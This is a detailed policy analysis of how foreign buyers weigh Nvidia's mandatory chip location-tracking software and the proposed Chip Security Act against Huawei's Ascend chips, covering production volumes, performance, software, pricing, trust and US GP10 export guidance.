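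Some operators wanted the software before anyone required it. Lambda, an American cloud company, and IREN, which runs data centres, tested it early, and Lambda's chief scientist praised its warnings of failing hardware. His praise appeared in Nvidia's launch post, so it is partly advertising, but an operator with thousands of GPUs does need to know which ones are overheating. A commercial data centre would usually collect the readings that a suspicious ministry might not want to share, but with this software Nvidia also receives a copy.

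### From optional to required

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neocloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It said the software lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery, so the software adds to the physical checks.

The requirement applies only to neoclouds, not to all foreign buyers, so on its face it leaves out a ministry that runs its own machines. It is less clear whether it covers a state-backed AI company or a telecoms operator that rents out part of its capacity, because Nvidia did not define the term. As Voltgrid News points out, Nvidia also gave no start date and did not say which generations of chip the requirement covers or what will happen to a company that refuses. Nor did it say whether BIS will see the data only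 during an audit or at other times too.

Nvidia said that more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs were already using the software. That is equivalent to less than 2% of the roughly 6 million AI chips that Somala and Bye expect Nvidia to make in 2026. The 100,000 include chips at American operators such as Lambda, so the number using the software in third countries must be smaller. Most foreign buyers have not yet used the feature that is said to deter them.

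Nvidia's partner scheme may have put pressure on some providers in Southeast Asia to accept monitoring. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies there had to join a monitoring programme to qualify for official partner status. A provider could then decline, but it would not qualify as an official partner of the supplier it most depends on.

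The November announcement weakens one of Nvidia's defences. In 2025, the company distinguished optional features that the user controls from functions that a manufacturer imposes. A neocloud in Malaysia will still install the program itself, but it can no longer refuse without risking its chip supply. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, cites Bloomberg's description of the change as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia made the announcement the day before Huang was due to face questions in Congress, so it is hard to know how much the company believed customers would accept tracking and how much it needed to satisfy lawmakers.

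### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act could reach many more buyers. It would apply when a company exports a covered chip or an owner transfers one, whether to another country or within the same one. Buyers' obligations would depend on which mechanism the Commerce Department chose, and Newsroom America describes three.

Facility inspections would require the buyer to admit someone to count or examine its equipment. This is intrusive for a day or two but requires no connection to an outside server. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, presents on-site audits as a way to protect air-gapped data centres, which have no link to the internet. Inspections would suit a police or defence agency that can tolerate an escorted visitor but not a permanent outside connection.

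Company attestation would be less demanding. The buyer would declare that its chips were where they should be, and the chips would not need to sign anything. The buyer would disclose only what it wrote in the declaration, but could face penalties if the declaration was false.

The strictest option is a ping, in which a GPU would signal its location when it came online. The buyer would need to keep the chip connected to a landmark server at a known location. A commercial cloud company already has such connections, but an isolated government site would have to add them, which could be a much larger burden than the cost of the software.

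The bill would also require companies to report to BIS when a check failed to confirm that a chip had stayed out of forbidden countries. The committee's text, which Rehman quotes, first allows reasonable time to verify or repair the checking mechanism, which matters for honest buyers because network faults can delay a ping. The bill would also let Commerce keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. A government that cares about sovereignty might mind this record more than the ping, since it would give Washington an up-to-date list of who has the chips.

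Supporters of the bill have exaggerated somewhat in answering fears of a kill switch. The CAIS Action Fund claims in its fact sheet that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. Under the clause it quotes, the Act cannot be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. The clause does not ban these mechanisms, though it is still valuable to buyers.

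More rules could follow the first set. Commerce would have up to two years to assess stronger mechanisms, then up to two more to require any it thought appropriate. A buyer signing for a system in early 2027 could therefore face new requirements for additional chips around 2030 or 2031. Buyers who expect to expand might reasonably worry more about these future requirements than about the current software.

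The Chip Security Act is not yet law, and its best chance is to be included in the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October 2026. The Act was one of three chip-security bills that negotiators were considering for it. They were still discussing the Act on 18 November, with a final text due in December.

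### Whether the technology is ready

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the proposed mechanisms potentially infeasible. But Foster, who once designed chips as a particle physicist, told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, they said "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America adds that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked for confirmation.

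Foster is a sponsor of the bill and his account is second-hand, so it would be weak evidence on its own. But independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that the technology was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's decision to require its own location tool also makes it hard to argue that no such tool can work. If existing chips can already be tracked through software, buyers will not have to accept a slower chip or wait long for a new design.

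CSET compared the available methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and concluded that a central system of timed pings would work best, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It rated pings above other geolocation methods, inventory software, and inspections by video or mail. Pings would also cost less than physical inspections in the long run as the number of chips grew.

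CSET estimates that such a system would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost". *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an older study by the research institute IAPS, gave a more optimistic estimate of less than $1 million to set up a purely software-based scheme and maintain it for several years. The two estimates are compatible if IAPS counted only the basic software and CSET has in mind a larger system with many landmarks and inspectors to investigate leads.

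The cost per chip looks small. As an illustration, a full system costing $100 million a year, a hundred times the IAPS figure, would add about $17 to each chip if spread over Nvidia's annual output. A top GPU sells for about $30,000, so the real figure would have to be far higher than $100 million to affect a buyer's choice of supplier.

CSET's proposals on who should run the system may matter more to foreign buyers than the cost. CSET recommends that one body, such as BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party, always know where each chip is supposed to be, even after it changes hands. Owners would lose some freedom to resell quietly. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET also wants a third party certified by BIS to operate the servers. This might appeal to a buyer that doesn't want Nvidia to see its readings, but probably not to one that objects to American oversight, because BIS would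 still approve the operator.

The researchers think location checks would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warn that the methods have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. If they are right, Washington is unlikely to give up licensing and inspections in exchange for tracking.

### China's objection to the H20

The clearest hostile reaction by a government came from China. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with US limits on sales to China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and American experts' claims that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. At the time, the Chip Security Act was a bill less than three months old and imposed no requirements.

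Nvidia denied the allegation within days. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*, the company said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It also cited the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption device with built-in government access, which had undermined trust in American communications equipment. Nvidia argued that hackers would eventually be able to use any hidden access too.

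In this reply, Nvidia addressed kill switches and backdoors directly but was less categorical about location software. It accepted that optional features such as a phone's "find my phone" function were different, because the user controls them. Four months later it announced optional location software, and a year after that it made the software compulsory for foreign neoclouds. Nvidia has not introduced a kill switch, so it has kept to the central part of its denial, but a Chinese official could fairly point out that the location software did not stay optional.

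China is a poor guide to what third countries will do. By August 2025, Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from using Nvidia's H20, but American tracking is meant to keep advanced chips out of China, and China regards the United States as its main strategic rival. China also has an industrial reason to cast doubt on Nvidia, since companies that stop buying the H20 may buy from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers instead. A government without its own chip industry gives up far more when it turns Nvidia away.

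The episode shows that suspicion can arise before any feature exists. Beijing opened an inquiry in response to a mere proposal in Washington, and a third-country government that already distrusted the United States could react in the same way. A rival's sales staff might also quote Nvidia's own warnings about remote control to that government's officials. Reading Fleet Intelligence's code would not reassure officials who fear what Washington might demand next.

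### What sellers and buyers have said about tracking

Most predictions that foreign customers will object have come from American trade groups. Export Compliance Daily also mentions policy experts who expected location tracking to raise major privacy concerns among customers and perhaps lead to more intrusive controls. These concerns are reasonable, but they are outsiders' predictions of how buyers will react.

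Richard Rudometkin is head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller of Nvidia systems with a regional hub in Malaysia. On the day of Nvidia's announcement, he told the trade magazine CRN that Washington's new licensing rules for the region were "another hurdle". He said honest customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now had to go through a whole new layer of compliance (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

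Rudometkin was far more relaxed about the tracking software. He told Martin that if promising to install it would help his customers get approval for GPUs, "by all means, we're going to do it". He sells Nvidia systems for a living, so he has every reason to accept Nvidia's terms, and he cannot speak for a ministry that worries about American access. But his customers are the kind of commercial buyers the November requirement affects, and he feared delays for them.

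## How many Ascend chips Huawei can export, and how good they are

The second premise is that Huawei can supply an acceptable substitute to buyers who refuse Nvidia's tracking software. Whether it can depends on the size of the order and what the buyer will use the chips for. In 2026, Huawei can probably equip a ministry or telecoms operator that wants a few thousand chips to run existing AI models. It can't come close to filling an order as large as those from the Gulf, and its chips are much weaker for training large new models.

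### From die to finished chip

An AI chip starts on a silicon wafer, a disc about 30 cm across. The manufacturer prints circuits onto the wafer layer by layer, cuts it into rectangles called dies, and throws away the faulty ones. A packaging plant then mounts the working dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the model's data and feed it to the dies quickly. Huawei can then put the packaged chip on a card and build a server around it. A shortage at any of these steps limits the number of finished chips.

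Huawei relies mainly on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. US export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, so it uses older machines and prints the finest patterns in several passes, which takes longer and creates more chances for error. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best mass-production process has about half the transistor density of the one TSMC will use for Nvidia's Rubin chips. An Ascend takes around eight months to go from blank wafer to packaged chip, while TSMC needs about three for a similar process, according to JPMorgan estimates quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026).

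Large dies make the problem worse, because a bigger rectangle is more likely to contain a defect. A standard approximation is:

share of working dies = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

Huawei's 910C has two dies of about 6.65 cm² each, and the newer 950 has two of about 4 cm². At a hypothetical rate of 0.2 defects per cm², 26% of the larger dies would work, compared with 45% of the smaller ones. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies so that more of them would work. TSMC made many of the 910C's dies, but the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

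By late 2025, SMIC's capacity was becoming less of a constraint. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that making millions of Ascend dies a month would take at most 20,000 wafers. It forecast that SMIC could process at least 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of that year.

Memory is now the tighter limit. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that this was enough for one to two million Ascend chips and expects it to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is supposed to supply replacements, but *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet producing HBM in volume in late November 2026. Huawei was already shipping chips with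 HBM by then but had not named the supplier.

Huawei has responded by splitting the 950 into two versions. The 950PR uses slower memory that Chinese firms can make in quantity, and the 950DT gets the scarce HBM.

### How many chips Huawei makes

Published figures for Huawei's annual output range from 200,000 to 1.5 million chips, but they cover different years and some count only part of the output. The lowest is from a senior Trump administration official, who said in mid-2025 that Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg, in a report republished by Advisor Perspectives, pointed out that this left out a stock of 2.9 million 910B dies that Huawei had obtained from TSMC. Each 910C uses two of these dies, so the stock was enough for up to 1.45 million 910Cs, if Huawei had enough memory for them.

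Estimates that include the stock are about four times as high. SemiAnalysis projected 805,000 Ascends for 2025, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, and Epoch AI later estimated 800,000. If these estimates and the official's figure for new production are both right, roughly three-quarters of Huawei's chips that year relied on dies from Taiwan.

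Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend range (Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*). In March 2026, the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2026) cited two insiders who said Huawei would ship about 750,000 of the new 950PRs that year. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of 1.5 million chips consists of 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs. Its figure for the 910C is lower than Huawei's reported plan because it is based on how many chips Huawei could make with the remaining foreign memory.

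The number of 950DTs is the least certain. Epoch AI assumes that Chinese companies will supply enough HBM for 240,000 of them and smugglers will supply enough for another 80,000. If Downing is right about the state of Chinese HBM, some of the 240,000 may be delayed until 2027. Without any 950DTs, the total would be about 1.2 million. This matters for exports because the 950DT is the version Huawei has been offering abroad.

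### What is left for export

Chinese demand exceeded a million processors in 2025, according to Bloomberg. Even on the higher estimate, Huawei made only about 800,000, so it had no surplus. Its 2026 output of 1.5 million would exceed Chinese demand only if that demand had grown by less than half. The comparison is rough because some of the demand was for chips from Nvidia or other Chinese makers, but it suggests that Chinese customers would have bought most of the chips Huawei exports.

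Several things have increased demand for Ascend since then. Washington bars sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, and Beijing has barred state-funded data centres from using foreign AI chips, according to OODA Loop's *China’s AI chip pivot accelerates as US export restrictions bite*. The two insiders told RTHK that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order the 950PR. Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* that analysts expected both companies to gain a considerably larger share of China's AI servers. Huawei also raised its prices sharply in the summer of 2026, mainly because memory had become more expensive, though it would have found that cost harder to pass on if it had unsold chips.

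Huawei can still export chips if it is willing to make Chinese customers wait, and its known offers have been a small enough share of its output to make this easy. A sale of 3,000 910Bs, in line with its 2025 offers, would have used 0.4% of the 800,000 chips it made that year, or 1.5% if the US official's figure of 200,000 is right. In August 2026, Huawei bid to supply Egypt with 2,008 chips, as Stan (2026) reports in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*. That is 0.13% of Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output for the year. The bid's 1,408 top-end chips would take about 0.4% of the 950DTs.

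A larger project would not take much of Huawei's output either. Malaysia is considering Huawei chips for a $494 million sovereign AI project, according to Stan's *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (2026). If the government spent the whole budget on 950DTs at the price Huawei was quoting that September, it would get about 13,000. That is less than 1% of Huawei's output, though around 4% of its 950DTs.

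Deals in the Gulf in 2025 were much larger, covering well over a million American chips. Epoch AI puts Huawei's entire 2026 output at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, which on paper equals about 260,000 of Nvidia's B300, a recent Blackwell chip. If Huawei exported 5% of its output, foreign buyers would get 75,000 chips with the computing power of about 13,000 B300s. That could supply 37 projects the size of Egypt's, but it would make little difference to a state-backed AI company building one of the world's largest data centres.

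In 2025, Huawei kept the 910C for Chinese firms and offered foreign buyers the older 910B, but a year later it was bidding abroad with its best chip. Supply may have eased, or Huawei may have decided that winning a first foreign customer was worth disappointing a few Chinese customers. The second explanation fits better with the rise in prices.

Huawei's plan to start small abroad and ship larger volumes later depends on Chinese memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, hardly more than in 2026, when it still had foreign memory to use up. Smuggling, or slower memory of the kind in the 950PR, could raise the figure. Production could grow much faster after 2028, reaching 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 by an optimistic calculation. A customer signing in 2027 would therefore have reason to doubt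 that Huawei could deliver a big expansion within two years, but less reason to doubt that it could do so by the end of the decade.

### Beijing's influence on exports

The Chinese government influences where the chips go. OODA Loop summarises Wall Street Journal reporting that officials oversee the allocation of scarce high-end chips. Officials who decide which Chinese firms get chips could also favour or block a foreign sale, even without a written rule.

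On 16 October 2026, Beijing published a draft revision of its catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict design technology for AI chips that place several dies side by side on a shared base (2.5D) or stack them (3D). The draft would also cover large computing clusters, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026).

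The catalogue covers technology, meaning designs and know-how, and Global Times mentions no ban or quota on finished Ascend chips. Analysts it quotes expect that companies can keep exporting restricted technologies if they follow the rules. Buying from Huawei would free a foreign government from US export licences, but it might need Beijing's approval if it wanted Huawei to share the design of a large cluster or help it develop its own chips.

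### How the chips compare

A chip's speed depends on the precision of the numbers it processes, so chipmakers quote several speeds for each chip. Epoch AI compares chips by total processing power, a measure from US export rules. This is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes, calculated at whichever precision gives the highest result.

A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. The Ascend 950 reaches 1 petaflop with 8-bit numbers and scores 8. The H100 reaches about 2 and scores 16. Nvidia's B300 does best with 4-bit numbers, reaching 13.5 petaflops and scoring 54. On paper, the 950 is therefore half as powerful as an H100, and the B300 is 6.75 times as powerful as the 950.

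| Chip | Peak computing (H100 = 1) | Memory | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | about 0.4 | 64 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 910C | about 0.8 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | up to 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 3.4 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |

A third-country buyer that has a US licence, or doesn't need one, can order Nvidia's B300. The Ascend 910B that Huawei was offering in 2025 has about an eighth of the B300's computing power. The full Egyptian order would equal roughly 300 B300s, or about four of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

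The Ascend 950 is slower on paper than the 910C it replaces, mostly because its dies are smaller. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* found this drop in Huawei's own roadmap and put the best American chips at about five times the power of Huawei's best at the time. Both the paper and Epoch AI project that the gap will reach about seventeen times in 2027, as Nvidia's newer chips arrive. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, is also due in 2027, according to The Straits Times, but Epoch AI doesn't expect an Ascend to come near Nvidia's 2024 chips until the 970 in late 2028.

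Peak computing matters most for training and for the first stage of inference, called prefill, when the model reads the user's request. In the second stage, called decode, the model writes the answer one piece at a time and must fetch data from memory for each piece. Memory speed often limits how fast it can do this, and the 950DT's memory is half as fast as a B300's and slightly faster than an H100's. For a ministry that wants a staff chatbot, the 950DT would be much closer to Nvidia's chips than it is in peak computing. The 950PR is meant for prefill, so a buyer who could get only that version would have a weaker system for writing answers.

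### Linking weaker chips together

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system uses optical cables to connect 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks. Each chip can send data to any other at 400 GB/s, while each of the 72 chips in Nvidia's Blackwell rack can send at 900 GB/s. The Huawei system has over five times as many chips, so it can still hold larger models and do more calculations than one Nvidia rack.

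It also uses far more electricity. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that CloudMatrix draws about 560 kW and reaches 300 petaflops with 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's rack of GB200 chips draws about 145 kW and reaches 180 petaflops. Matching CloudMatrix would take about 1.7 such racks, drawing around 240 kW. At 10 cents per kWh, the extra 320 kW would cost about $280,000 a year. That is tolerable for a system costing millions, particularly where energy is cheap, but getting enough power to the site may be harder than paying for it. With a fixed power supply, a site could run less than half as much AI on Ascend as on Nvidia's GB200 chips.

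Huawei's next system, the 8,192-chip Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due in the last quarter of 2026. Huawei puts 64 chips in a rack, joins 16 racks into a pod of 1,024, and links eight pods. Each chip can send about 1 TB/s over the network, but data going to a distant chip may have to share links with traffic from thousands of others. Performance therefore depends on whether the software can keep most traffic between neighbouring chips. Epoch AI considers large systems the area where Huawei competes best, but Huawei hasn't published the network figures needed to check how good the SuperPoD is.

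According to IEEE ComSoc, Xu, a senior Huawei executive, has conceded that a single Ascend chip cannot match an Nvidia chip, but he says the SuperPoDs will be the world's most powerful systems for years. A foreign customer is unlikely to get a full-size SuperPoD soon. The 1,408 top-end chips in the Egyptian bid would fill only 22 of its 128 racks, at 64 chips per rack. A system that size would give the buyer little of the advantage in numbers that Huawei's strategy depends on.

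### CANN, CUDA and DeepSeek

Programmers usually write AI models in general-purpose tools such as PyTorch, and a layer of software beneath translates each operation into instructions for a particular chip. Nvidia's layer is CUDA, and Huawei's, first released in 2018, is CANN. Both include kernels, small programs designed to carry out one operation as fast as the chip allows. Code that uses only common operations may move between CUDA and CANN fairly easily. But a company that has written its own CUDA kernels has to rewrite and test them for Ascend, and a poor kernel can leave much of a chip idle.

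DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, tried to train its R2 model on Ascend but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI cites this as an example of how difficult Ascend is to work with and judges Huawei's CANN software to be years behind Nvidia's CUDA.

By late 2026, DeepSeek was having much more success with inference. On 30 September, it released Ascend versions of several of its programming tools. One of them, TileLang, lets engineers describe a calculation in general terms, and a compiler then produces the kernel for the chip. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe a trade in which Huawei needed a leading AI developer to prove its chips and DeepSeek needed more computing power than it could buy. They call the Huawei ecosystem "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek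 to rely mainly on it by 2028, or even 2027.

That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's verdict, though the two assessments may partly concern different things. Software that is mature enough for DeepSeek, whose engineers write their own kernels and work closely with Huawei, can still be hard to use for a telecoms operator with a small AI team. CANN may also have improved quickly. RTHK's sources said Chinese firms were happier with the 950PR than with earlier chips because it was more compatible with CUDA.

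On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend for its own customers (TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026)). The company's performance figures, reported in 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), come from live traffic on the Ascend 950DT. Users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first piece of an answer, then received about 138 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, much faster than anyone could read.

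Those are good results, but they depend heavily on the kind of requests involved. The average request was about 98,000 tokens long, and the system had already processed and stored 97.2% of the input, leaving only around 2,800 new tokens to read per request. At full load, each card handled 930,000 input tokens a second counting the stored text, but only 26,000 without it. A law firm asking repeated questions about the same long contract would benefit much more from this kind of storage than a public chatbot answering thousands of unrelated short questions.

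The figures show that Ascend can serve a leading Chinese model well, but not how many more chips or how much more power it needs than Nvidia, because DeepSeek did not publish the same test on Nvidia chips. The figures also don't cover training, and the attempt to train R2 on Ascend failed. The published code removes much of the work that made Ascend unattractive for a third-country ministry that wants to run a DeepSeek model on its own machines. A neocloud gains less, because its tenants bring their own models and CUDA code.

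### Price, credit and delivery

Buyers usually assume that Ascend is cheaper, and until recently it probably was. Epoch AI assumed a price of about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar as the 950DT but the same memory speed per dollar, so a buyer who only wanted to run existing models could have found Huawei's offer competitive.

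By September 2026, however, Huawei was quoting Chinese customers more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months before. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, attributes the rise to the cost of HBM. At the new price, a B300 gives over six times as much computing and nearly twice as much memory speed per dollar as a 950DT. Huawei might charge foreign customers less to win its first contracts, but it would then earn less than by selling the same chips at home.

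A card that stays busy can earn back its price quickly, though the buyer must also pay for servers, electricity and staff. DeepSeek calculated that each card brings in about 118 yuan an hour at its off-peak prices. At that rate, a 250,000-yuan card running day and night would earn back its price in about three months, before those other costs. A company with that many paying users would care less about the price of a chip than about getting it soon. Price would matter more to a ministry, which has no chatbot revenue to offset it.

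Credit can matter as much as a discount. Chinese state banks have long helped Huawei sell telecoms equipment, and in 2009 China Development Bank agreed to provide up to $30 billion in credit to Huawei's customers. It is unclear whether they would do the same for Ascend systems. The telecoms operator in the earlier invented example would pay $60 million for its Huawei system. If it could borrow the money over five years at 3% instead of 9%, it would save $2.3 million a year, which is worth about $9 million today. That is six times the $1.5 million it would spend on staff to run Nvidia's monitoring software. But if chips made up half of the $60 million, a 30% rise in chip prices would add $9 million and cancel the saving.

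Fast delivery may be Huawei's best selling point for buyers who would need a US licence. Huawei offered to finish Egypt's data centres within 12 months. Since an Ascend takes about eight months to make, Huawei would almost certainly have to fill such an order from chips already in production, ahead of Chinese customers. A buyer should therefore ask how firm its place in the queue is, because a delay at Huawei would be as harmful as a delay in US licensing.

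Operators that already use Huawei's networks have other reasons, unrelated to speed, to consider its AI chips. Their staff know Huawei's engineers, their contracts already cover maintenance, and Huawei can combine AI servers and network equipment in a single offer. These ties lower the cost and risk of trying the chips. Observers could easily mistake a sale made for these reasons as one that Nvidia lost because of tracking.

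### Renting Ascend from abroad

Renting removes much of the risk for the buyer. In 2025, Huawei was already offering foreign customers remote access to a CloudMatrix 384 in China when it wasn't prepared to export the 910C. Its new overseas Ascend 950 service is more ambitious. According to TechNode, Huawei says the service can keep a training run going for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes, and that it processes 20% more tokens than the previous generation. TechNode reported these company claims only a day after the service opened to foreigners.

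Renting out chips gives Huawei flexibility, since it can rent the same chip to a foreign company one week and a Chinese one the next. A customer in Cairo is about 8,000 km from Shenzhen, so a signal's round trip would take at least 80 ms, and probably twice that over real cables, but a chatbot user would hardly notice the delay. Renting doesn't increase the number of chips, so a large foreign customer would still compete with Chinese ones for capacity.

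A government that wants sovereign AI gets little sovereignty this way, because its data may leave the country, Huawei's staff run the servers, and Huawei can end the service or raise the price. Local data centres would help, and in June 2026 Huawei's cloud division was considering deploying Ascend in Latin America. A Chinese company would still operate the servers, though. These drawbacks may not matter much to a start-up that wants to test a model for a few weeks.

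### Whom a buyer has to trust

Buyers who dislike American oversight have to decide whether they would prefer Chinese access. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Huawei has repeatedly said it would never help Beijing spy on customers, but a foreign ministry cannot test that promise. In 2018, Le Monde reported that servers at the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China paid for, had sent data to Shanghai every night for years. Huawei had supplied equipment for the building. China denied the report, Huawei denied any part in a breach, and the African Union signed a new cooperation agreement with the company the following year.

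Fear of Chinese spying therefore does not always deter buyers who have other reasons to keep working with Huawei. Poor engineering may be as real a danger as spying. In 2019, a British oversight board reported serious security flaws in Huawei's telecoms equipment, which it did not believe resulted from Chinese state interference. Attackers from any country can exploit weak code.

American suppliers have trust problems too. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed the US National Security Agency intercepting American-made network equipment on its way to foreign customers and installing surveillance tools. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American courts order US technology companies to hand over data they control, even when it is stored abroad. The law matters most to customers who rent chips from an American cloud provider. Nvidia receives much less data from customers who own their chips, though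 its monitoring software collects a year of readings on how heavily those chips are used.

Owning the chips reduces a buyer's exposure to either supplier. A defence ministry could run Ascend or Nvidia chips at a site with no outside connection and control every update. It would still have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware, and Huawei's engineers might need access to keep a complicated cluster running. If it chose Nvidia, it would also have to meet any licence conditions, such as inspections.

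Buyers will differ in how much they would pay to avoid each government. Egypt and Poland are unlikely to pay the same, and a country with a border dispute with China may rule out Huawei at any price. If a ministry turned down Nvidia because Washington might learn how busy its chips were, renting Ascend chips in China would not solve its problem, because its documents would pass through Huawei's servers.

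## The US warning against using Ascend chips abroad

The third premise is that buyers who find Ascend good enough, and available in sufficient quantity, can use it despite pressure from Washington. The main legal obstacle is guidance BIS issued on 13 May 2025. By its reasoning, a company in Egypt or Malaysia might breach US export rules merely by running a chip that a Chinese company designed and a Chinese factory made.

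### How American law reaches a Chinese chip

BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) is only three pages long and creates no new law. Instead, BIS applied its existing rules, the Export Administration Regulations, to Chinese AI chips. The argument has five steps:

1. US export rules cover some goods that companies make entirely abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, they can cover a foreign chip if its designers used certain American software or technology, or if the factory's equipment derives from such technology. BIS considers this likely for all advanced Chinese AI chips.
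2. Making such a chip therefore takes US licences. The designer needs one to send its design files to the factory, and the factory needs another to send back the finished chips. A licence may also be necessary if certain companies on the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign organisations, take part. Huawei has been on that list since 2019.
3. BIS presumes that nobody obtained these licences. "These chips were likely developed or produced in violation of U.S. export controls," it wrote.
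4. General Prohibition 10 (GP10) forbids people to deal in goods covered by US rules if they know of a breach connected with those goods. Buying, using, storing, transporting, financing and servicing all count as dealing.
5. "Knowledge" includes being aware that a breach is highly probable. Since BIS has now publicly declared a breach highly probable, a buyer can hardly plead ignorance.

The reasoning resembles the law on handling stolen goods, under which someone can commit an offence by buying a painting they know was probably stolen.

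BIS had used GP10 in this way once before. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) explains that the agency traditionally applied the rule to companies that had reported their own illegal exports, which then had to leave the goods alone until BIS gave permission. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, BIS published a list of aircraft that had apparently flown into Russia or Belarus in breach of US controls. Anyone who serviced a listed plane, even inside Russia, risked punishment. That list identified individual aircraft, whereas with Ascend, BIS presumes a breach for every chip above a certain power from any company headquartered in China.

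A buyer can in theory rebut the presumption. BIS tells buyers to confirm with their supplier that US authorisation exists for both the production technology and the chip. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) calls this challenging in practice, which is probably an understatement, since Huawei would have to show licences that Washington is very unlikely to have granted. The law firm adds that none of the usual licence exceptions apply and that a user would need a separate waiver. BIS promises not to pursue anyone who obtains a chip solely to analyse its technical capabilities. A ministry could therefore take an Ascend chip apart in a laboratory, but the exemption would not cover using one to run a trial chatbot for its staff.

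### Whether the warning covers the Ascend 950

BIS named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. It called this list "not exhaustive" and said it would update it as needed. The presumption applies to any Chinese chip that meets the technical definition in category 3A090 of the US control list.

The Ascend 950, which Huawei is now offering abroad, almost certainly falls under category 3A090, which includes data-centre chips that score at least 4,800 on the official measure of total processing power. Epoch AI gives the 950 a score of 8, but it uses petaflops while BIS uses teraflops, so the official figure would be 8,000. A buyer who chose the 950 because it isn't on the list of named chips would gain little legal protection.

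The list appears to have stayed the same since May 2025. *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in Deccan Chronicle, still treated the 910C as the chip Washington had warned about and the 950 as a separate, newer product. BIS's later guidance on sales to Chinese-owned companies, which Greenberg Traurig analysed, did not address the use of Ascend chips.

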